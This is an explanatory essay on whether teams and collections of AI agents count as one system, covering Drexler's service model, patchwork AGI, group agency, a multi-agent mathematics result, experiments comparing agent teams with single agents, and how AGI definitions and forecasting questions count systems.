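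*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that a single fast intellect could do almost anything a comparable collective could, because a collective has to divide the work and spend effort communicating. Someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and describes collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to it.

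### General capability without a general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general capability requires neither a single mind nor a closely integrated group. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), each program performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, with limited time and resources. One service develops new programs to handle requests that no existing program can. Together, the services can perform a fully general range of tasks on demand, although no single agent among them can perform them all. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS serves the same function as the "G" in AGI.

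A development service would let the bundle of 100 specialists handle the new tasks on which it scored zero, so the generality would lie in that service. Drexler thinks this arrangement looks odd only because people learn and act with the same brain, while machine learning usually separates the two.

Drexler also denies that the services form a single agent. Each service may rationally pursue its own limited goal without the whole set pursuing any goal.

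In Drexler's model, as Rohin Shah summarises it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), superintelligence emerges from a vast collection of specialised services, without a single general agent. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but that he doubted many of the conclusions. Shah agreed that services would probably come first, since they need less computing power. But he expected a single agent trained end to end to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it, because end-to-end training had already overtaken systems divided into parts by hand in image recognition and language processing.

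Gwern Branwen had raised a different problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool gives advice and leaves the action to a person, who takes time to respond. In a field such as high-speed trading, the owner of a tool will therefore lose to the owner of an agent. Branwen added that agents are likely to be more intelligent, because choosing actions is also useful in thinking, such as when deciding which calculation to run next or which data to learn from.

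Drexler's model already allows for agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. In discussing competition, he distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. Speed can justify handing over control of tactical decisions, but in strategic decisions the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. This answers Branwen's point about speed better than his point about intelligence. A good development service would have to choose its own experiments and data, which would make it a capable agent. Only the limits on its task would distinguish it from the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

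Developments since 2019 support Shah's view of the parts, since the same large language models now translate, write code and answer medical questions. But people usually run these models as many separate copies, each with a limited job, which supports Drexler's view of how they are used.

### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a general system that nobody set out to build. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but each fall short of general intelligence. The economic reason they give is that the best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will keep using cheaper specialists. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents connect to tools and to each other, make it easy for one agent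 to pass work to another.

Their main example is a financial report:

1. Agent A receives the request and plans the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can. This increases coverage, but generality would depend largely on agent A, the orchestrator, which would have to divide up unfamiliar requests like a bundle's router. Tomašev and colleagues think a better orchestrator could suddenly turn a network into a patchwork AGI, though they think a patchwork AGI could also emerge gradually, or without any central orchestrator.

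A patchwork AGI might not arrive at a clear moment, and a network is harder to test than a single model. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose looking for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with each other.

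The phrase "no member can solve alone" is hard to apply because whether a member can solve a task depends on how long it may try and which tools it has. In the financial example, agent B might be able to produce the whole report if it had a document parser and a Python interpreter. Oddly, the group would also stop passing the test if one member became fully general, since that member could do everything alone.

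A company with human staff can already do a huge range of things that none of its employees can do alone, so a network of agents that includes people might trivially count as a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues accept this and distinguish cases by who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives and co-ordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert or physical jobs, the network is a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. If the agents do nearly all the work but people set the objectives, the network does not qualify even in this sense.

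### When a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, an agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. It must also be rational to some minimum degree, which includes holding views that are consistent with each other. A group can fail on consistency even when every member passes. Suppose that three AI agents check a proof that rests on two lemmas, or intermediate results, and is correct only if both lemmas are:

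| | Is lemma 1 correct? | Is lemma 2 correct? | Is the proof correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both lemmas and rejects the proof that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. A procedure that treats the members equally and settles each statement by the same rule, using only their views on that statement, can't guarantee complete and consistent results, even when every member's views are consistent.

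To be an agent, a group must therefore base some of its answers on others. The three agents could vote only on the lemmas and deduce from the results whether to accept the proof. The group would then accept a proof that two of its three members reject, and List and Pettit argue that a group can have a mind of its own in this sense.

By this standard, the bundle is not an agent, because it has no views or goals as a whole. A market isn't an agent either, although its prices combine information from thousands of traders. Tomašev and colleagues would accept both a firm-like group and a market-like system as a possible patchwork AGI, so their hypothesis doesn't require a group agent. A group agent also doesn't need general abilities, since ten agents that can only run a chess club could meet List and Pettit's conditions.

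### The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, a very large team of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

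A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them this result. Later, the staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* covers the dispute over credit with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster.

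| What to count | Number | Who would count this way |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One main model, in two versions, plus GPT-6 Astra for the Lean proof | Sun and colleagues |
| Agents | About 10,000 at once in the successful group | Bostrom, as the members of one collective |
| Systems | One, which contains many smaller systems | The OECD |
| Services | One, which solves mathematical problems | Drexler |
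| Patchwork AGIs | None | Tomašev and colleagues |
| Group agents | Perhaps one for each group | List and Pettit |

OpenAI does not give the number of running copies of the model. One copy can serve many agents at once, so there may have been far fewer than 10,000 copies.

The main model has two versions because OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained one when it became available during the work. The team kept working after the switch, much as a company does when its staff change.

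OpenAI's figures also give a rough idea of how closely integrated the agents were. While solving the problem, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents had sent all the messages, each would have sent about 270, or three an hour. So the agents did most of their thinking separately, although many agents may have read each message. In Simon's terms the team was nearly decomposable, and in Bostrom's it was a loose collective rather than a unified intellect.

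The team does not fit the patchwork hypothesis well. Its members were instances of the same model, so they differed in what they had read and tried but not in their underlying skills, and the team worked in only one field. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The staff chose the problem, decided where to send more agents and arranged the exchange of ideas between groups. That is too large a role for people to play even in the weaker form of patchwork AGI.

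List and Pettit's conditions distinguish the agents as a whole from the smaller groups within the project. Some groups were trying to prove the statement while others were trying to refute it, so the only consistent aim of the agents as a whole was to settle the question either way. OpenAI's staff held that aim, so if the whole project was a group agent, its members included people. The group that found the solution had its own aim, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how that group settled disagreements.

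OpenAI tried other problems too and used about 300 billion tokens in all. Willison calculated that the tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce the Navier–Stokes tokens, so the large team saved time. But OpenAI reports no comparison with agents that couldn't communicate, so the result doesn't show how much the messages contributed.

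### Teams against single agents

Experiments on smaller tasks give some idea. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents whose answers a program simply puts together
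- agents under a central orchestrator
- agents that discuss the task with each other
- a hybrid that has an orchestrator and some direct discussion

All had the same tools and instructions, and the single agent got more rounds of work to make up for having no colleagues.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
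| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied between tasks, largely because of how they were structured. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a building game, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

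Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the office tasks are an exception and the statistical model behind it explained just 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. Kim and colleagues matched the number of rounds, but the teams still used 58% to 515% more tokens. The teams' losses therefore came despite extra computation, which may account for some of their gains.

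Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and each of five team designs the same budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several facts in succession. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a team that debated the question averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39.0% against 38.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

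Their explanation is a theorem from information theory:

```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything in the single agent's context, and *M* is a message that an agent writes from *C*. The quantity *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. *M* can omit information about *Y* that is in *C*, but can't add any. An agent with the whole context could also write *M* for itself and then reason as the recipient would, so at its best it does at least as well as the recipient.

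The theorem assumes the best possible use of the context, but real models overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when that happens. It also assumes that one agent can have the whole context, but no model could have taken in 130 billion tokens of work on Navier–Stokes.

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used an automatic procedure to improve the instructions for a single agent and for a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. The procedure was allowed the same number of model calls for each. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The procedure left the planner and the critic with empty instructions. This evidence is narrow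 because every role used the same small model, with 7 billion parameters.

Teams have done better on long programming jobs. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, gave agents a finished program without its source code and asked them to rebuild it. Teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and the study did not test what one agent could do with the same budget. Extra agents helped most during planning, when they could explore different parts of the program's behaviour at the same time. Beyond four agents, adding more to write code helped little, because they split the program into more files that the lead agent had to fit together.

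The strongest result for teams at a fixed budget comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They chose 12 long tasks where a program could score every attempt, including formal proofs and speeding up code on graphics processors. Each agent used a model with 27 billion parameters and worked for 12 hours. They compared 100 separate agents with ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, and counted only the best result from each arrangement. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one set of proofs, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

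Their explanation is that the best of *N* attempts depends on both the average and the spread:

```
expected best = μ + σ × a_N
```

The average score of one attempt is μ, σ is its standard deviation, and *a_N* is how far the best of *N* random draws from a bell curve typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, the formula gives:

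| Arrangement | μ | σ | Attempts | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 |

The teams have fewer attempts, but each attempt is much better on average. The formula predicts an advantage of 13%, and the measured advantage was 17%. Communication helped beyond the number of agents, since one team of ten averaged 79.0 while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Giving a single agent more time helped much less. Its average rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12, while two agents working together for 6 hours, the same total agent time, gained 5.4 points.

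These findings are compatible with those of Tran and Kiela. A short question with closely linked steps gives a team little to divide, and each message between agents may lose information. On a long task, a single agent can get stuck, and another agent's discovery can save it hours.

But more communication did not keep helping. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and ten teams of ten did better every time, by 8% to 30%. Teams also did worse when one agent managed the others. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit on efficiency in web development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. OpenAI's successful group was a hundred times larger than the largest team in Wang and colleagues' experiments and ran on a far stronger model, so the best size evidently isn't fixed.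 But the best use of 100 agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments was less unified than a single team, since nine of the ten small teams contributed nothing to the final answer.

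## How definitions of general AI and forecasting questions say what counts

A forecast of when "the first general AI" will arrive needs a rule for deciding what counts as one AI system, because people can count the same team of agents as one system or as thousands. The best-known attempt is in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question that about 1,800 forecasters have answered.

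### Four tasks and one "unified" system

An early version of the question had a bolder title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It defined a general AI as "a single unified software system" that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a program and try to tell which is which. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for fooling the judges in text alone.
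- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to know that "it" means the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
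- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The time limit makes the game a serious obstacle. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, whereas the usual benchmark for Atari-playing programs allows 200 million.

Metaculus counts a system as unified if it is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or describe its progress and identify objects while playing a game. It describes this requirement as "a provision that the system not simply be cobbled together" from sub-systems specialised to tasks like the four listed, more than a demand for introspection.

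The clause therefore sets two tests. Anyone can check whether a program explains itself by using it, but checking whether it was cobbled together requires examining how it was built.

### The harder question

A second Metaculus question, open since August 2020, drops the word "weakly". It has nearly the same unity clause and four harder tasks, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, lists in full:

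- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and do their best to unmask the program.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robotic equipment.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single answer to each.

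The third condition has since become easier to meet. Copies of the question from February and March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, still require a 90% average but no longer set a minimum for each subject. A system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last would average 91%, so it would pass the newer version but fail the older one.

The question's programming condition distinguishes a single answer from the case where a model generates several outputs and someone picks the best. This distinction is hard to apply if a scaffold has a model write 100 programs, tries them on test cases it made up itself, and submits one, because the model has given 100 answers but the system only one. Since the question is about a system, the submission should probably count, but a forecaster who was thinking of the bare model would disagree.

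### How the medians have moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast for the weaker question was 2050 in early 2020, later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that moved to January 2026. The median has moved much less since 2024.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus |
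| Early 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Spring 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Both questions were still open in mid-2026. The median date for the weaker one was almost exactly what it had been two years before, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029 and a quarter on either side. The median date for general AI moved more than two years earlier between the spring and the middle of 2026.

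The weaker question's median stood still while AI improved quickly, probably because most of the list was already done and what remained depended on whether anyone would bother to make a general system learn an old video game within the limit. In March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) relayed a tally from the business professor Ethan Mollick, who credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

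### What the unity clause excludes

Mollick's tally includes three different models, and the clause clearly forbids adding up their results. But that restriction probably made little difference for those three tasks. In notes on the wave of progress in 2022 and 2023, the researcher Andy Matuschak was already confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could do all three. He thought the game was harder mainly because GPT-4 ran too slowly to play in real time.

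The clause also excludes four specialists behind a chain of if-statements, since none of them could say anything about what another was doing. But a programmer can fix that by adding a chatbot that reads the others' logs. Suppose that the game-playing program writes a line like this every second:

```
room 1 | on ladder | moving down | key: not yet | lives: 4
```

When asked what it is doing, the chatbot reads the latest lines, looks at a screenshot and replies that it is climbing down to fetch the key. It can also read and report the working of the program that solves SAT problems. The bundle now meets the half of the clause that outsiders can check, although it is just as cobbled together as before.

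Fluent explanations are weak evidence of unity in people, too. In one of Gazzaniga's experiments, only the right half of a split-brain patient's brain saw a snow scene. The left half, which controlled speech, saw a chicken's claw. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel to go with the snow, but he explained that he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

A better outside test would check whether information given to the system in conversation affects how it plays. The examiner could tell the system mid-game that the door on the left is a trap, and watch whether it plays differently. The log-reading chatbot could respond to the warning in conversation but couldn't change the play, because it sends no information to the program playing the game. A programmer could add that connection, but then the parts would really be working together.

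The clause has the opposite problem with a single network, which could satisfy it without being general. Someone could fine-tune an existing language model on conversations, pronoun puzzles, mathematics problems and the game. The result would have one set of weights and no sub-systems, and it could talk about everything it did. It would satisfy both halves of the clause but might be useless at a fifth task. Fine-tuning can even make a model worse at things it used to do well.

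Defenders of the question reply that the four tasks are so different that a single system able to do them all would almost have to be general. That is a reasonable guess about a system nobody had prepared for the test, but the only limit on preparation concerns SAT exams. The 100 hours apply to *Montezuma's Revenge* itself, so a developer could train the network on dozens of similar games beforehand.

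The clause doesn't apply to GPT-5 as it was at launch, because both its main models were general chatbots and neither was a sub-system "specialized to tasks like the above". The wording is less clear about a coding agent that, when given the game, writes and trains a small network to play it and then uses that network as a tool. A specialised sub-system plays the game, as in a bundle, but the agent made it without help. There is a good case for counting this as one system, since the agent's builders provided nothing for the game and the limit on play still applies, though a strict reader could disagree.

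Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* opened when the median forecast on Metaculus was October 18, 2025. One trader bet on No because of the game and the "unified system" requirement. Some forecasters evidently read the "unified system" clause, but they may not all interpret it the same way.

### Who decides

Under its early text, the weaker question can be resolved by either a demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decides by majority vote. The same kind of committee can resolve the harder question on its own judgement, without any demonstration or statement. The site's administrators assess whether the Turing test for the harder question was well designed.

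So three people may end up deciding whether a log-reading bundle is unified. They can use common sense, which helps because the clause is vague, but forecasters have to guess how they will apply it. A developer's statement is a worse basis for the decision, because a company has an interest in announcing the first general AI and can describe its own product as unified, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

Both questions resolve to the day when someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, so a ruling in 2028 could set a date in 2026.

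The Manifold market's outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts". One commenter refused to bet on those terms, saying that such experts are biased.

### Definitions that count something else

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. It defines high-level machine intelligence as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition uses the plural "machines" and doesn't require any one machine to do more than one task. A thousand separate products from a thousand companies would qualify if together they covered every task, even with no code connecting them. "Unaided" rules out human help, but not help from another machine.

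They asked some participants about occupations instead, and explicitly defined labour as fully automated when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it. For a list of 39 narrower tasks, they counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build something to do it within a year, even if no such system exists yet.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because "systems" is plural, a collection of systems could meet the definition if it worked without much supervision. The definition has had commercial consequences. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

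Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors (2020) defines transformative AI as software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she made more concrete as a roughly tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Either one program or a million together could meet this definition. Her calculation, however, estimates when someone could afford to train a single very large model that would have such an effect. Epoch AI gives its median as 2052. If a collection of cheaper models could do the same, the date might be earlier.

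Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues (2023), sorts systems by how well they perform and how broad they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how it does it, and don't require it to be deployed. A general system must also manage "metacognitive" tasks such as learning new skills, which a fixed bundle can't do, although the other criteria would seem to allow bundles. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table from *Levels of AGI*, in which Deep Blue and AlphaGo are narrow systems that outperform at least 99% of skilled adults.

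Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to having only two categories, narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Their scale describes intermediate cases better, but it measures how many tasks are covered, so a large bundle would easily reach a high level. Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists the aspects of human thinking that "an AGI system" should match.

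### One adult's abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI in the singular, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten broad abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total score. It explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all educated people from this standard, and it distinguishes human-level AI from "economy-level AI".

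GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Neither scored anything for storing new long-term memories.

It is unclear which system scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which used the router. They also gave it 6 of the 10 points for auditory processing, but separate models handled audio in ChatGPT, so those points seem to belong to the product. The 57% is therefore a score for something closer to a bundle of components, although the definition was written for a single mind.

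Hendrycks and colleagues designed the battery to stop systems from hiding a missing ability behind a strong one. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes the main example, in which models without lasting memory use very long inputs or an external database "to fake persistence". A scaffold that saves notes after each conversation and pastes them into the next may appear to a user to have memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such techniques as workarounds that conceal a weakness. Clark and Chalmers, who counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory, might well accept the notes as memory.

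The disagreement is about how well a scaffold can substitute for an ability the model lacks. Notes pasted into the model's input may be enough for it to recall a customer's name, but they are a poor substitute for learning a trade over several months, because the model has to work everything out afresh from the text. A test that required months of learning would distinguish a model with the ability from one relying on a scaffold, without anyone having to decide whether the scaffold is part of the system.

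The battery does less to rule out bundles of specialist systems. Most of its tests examine one ability at a time, so ten specialists together could earn most of the points. Only a few items, such as learning to associate a sound with a picture, need two abilities at once. Reynolds criticizes the equal weighting of abilities because a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%. He doubts that a system that can't retain new information should be called generally intelligent.

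*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't require the AI to act on its own initiative, but don't say whether a good result counts if it took careful prompting. A prompt is part of the system and not of the model, so this gap also leaves unclear whether their definition applies to the model or the whole system.

### Questions that let in any scaffold

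Some forecasting questions instead allow any assembly of models and code. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed people's predictions of the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development. One was RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. The question about RE-Bench allowed any scaffold, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.

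Allowing any scaffold suits a forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do research, because a laboratory would also use the best scaffold it could find. But it makes the forecast partly about human engineers, since the score can rise with a better model or with better code around an old one. Such a question should also specify whether the same scaffold has to run on every task. Otherwise an entrant could write a separate scaffold for each of the seven tasks, with much of the solution built in, and average the results.

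A limit on cost can partly replace a limit on parts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), quotes the definition used by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The definition requires AGI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This cap allows teams of agents, but very large teams would have difficulty staying under it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, which used about $6.5 million in tokens, would meet the cap only if the equivalent human effort cost at least $1.3 million.

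Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Its publishers grade their predictions every year and count one as correct only if all its conditions hold. They judged two of the previous ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong. This standard can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because the prediction states no conditions.

### Four programs under each definition

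The definitions give different verdicts on the same programs. To see where, suppose that the four example programs have these abilities:

- AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and does nothing else.
- The bundle has a separate specialist for every task that people now do for pay, each better and cheaper than a human worker, and one for each of the Metaculus tasks. The specialists work without supervision but exchange nothing, and the bundle can't learn.
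- The single network has one set of weights, and can do the four tasks of the weaker Metaculus question and explain itself. It is poor at everything else.
- The team of agents can do everything the bundle can, and can also learn new tasks. No member can do more than a small part of this, so the agents constantly pass work to each other.

| Definition | AlphaZero | Bundle | Single network | Team |
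|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | No | Yes | Up to the committee |
| General AI (Metaculus) | No | No | No | Up to the committee |
| Unaided machines (Grace and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | No | If growth speeds up enough | No | If growth speeds up enough |
| *Levels of AGI* | Narrow | Not general, as it can't learn | Narrow | General, if a team is a system |
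| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Most points, but not all | No | Yes, if a team is "an AI" |
| LEAP | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The bundle could meet the survey's definition and put everyone out of work without settling the weaker Metaculus question, while the single network could settle that question without meeting the survey's definition or changing anything. Both results are reasonable, because forecasters interested in jobs need a different definition from those interested in the progress of unified systems. But it is misleading to quote the dates from both as forecasts of "AGI".

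The team of agents is the hardest case and probably the most realistic. The agents are specialised sub-systems, but they exchange too much information to be fairly described as "cobbled together".

### Why the dates differ

Forecast dates for general AI range over almost a century.

| Forecast | Unit | When asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | A single unified software system | Mid-2026 | September 2027 |
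| General AI (Metaculus) | A single unified software system | Mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| AGI (LEAP) | AI, within a cost limit | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Every task (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |

Requiring a single system to do every task on a list can make the event happen later than if any collection of systems counts, but never earlier. If a collection counts, the event happens once every task on the list can be done by at least one system. If a single system has to do everything, it happens once one system can do the whole list, which also meets the condition for a collection.

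```
any collection:     T_set = max_k min_s t(s, k)
a single system:    T_one = min_s max_k t(s, k)

T_set ≤ T_one
```

The inequality always holds, because a single system that does everything is also a collection of one. For a fixed list of tasks, a looser definition of what counts as a system can make the date earlier or leave it unchanged, but can't delay it.

Mollick's tally gives an idea of how much the unity clause, which requires a single system to do all four tasks, can delay the event. If a specialist program masters *Montezuma's Revenge* within the limit in 2027, and the first single system to do all four tasks appears in 2028, the clause has delayed the event by a year. If the first program to master the game is a general model that can also do the other three tasks, the clause causes no delay.

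In the table, the forecasts with the looser definition of a single system have the later dates. "Unaided machines" includes every bundle that Metaculus excludes, yet the researchers' median for every task is about 17 years after the Metaculus median for general AI. The looser definition can't explain that gap, which must come from the tasks, the forecasters or the year they were asked. "Every task" covers far more than the four Metaculus tasks, including all manual work. The researchers also answered in 2023, and their dates for some things that have happened since were much too late. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three.

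The two Metaculus questions have nearly the same unity clause, so the three-year gap between their forecast dates reflects the harder tasks in one of them, and perhaps slightly different groups of forecasters. LEAP's date is later still, and its panel had to imagine AI beating top experts at nearly all desk work.

The unit doesn't explain the gap of almost 70 years between the forecasts for every task and every occupation either, since both versions refer to unaided machines. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising, because an occupation is made up of tasks. They suggest several possible reasons. Only the version about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The participants who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed their expectations. Some may have thought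 of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when businesses would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

Even the form of the answer made a large difference. People who named a year for a given probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who gave a probability for a given year.

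None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the unit, because no two forecasts differ only in the unit. An experiment could isolate it by assigning participants at random, as Grace and colleagues did to test the effect of the form of the answer. Half of the participants would estimate when any set of AI systems will be able to do a list of tasks, and the other half would estimate when a single system will be able to do them all.

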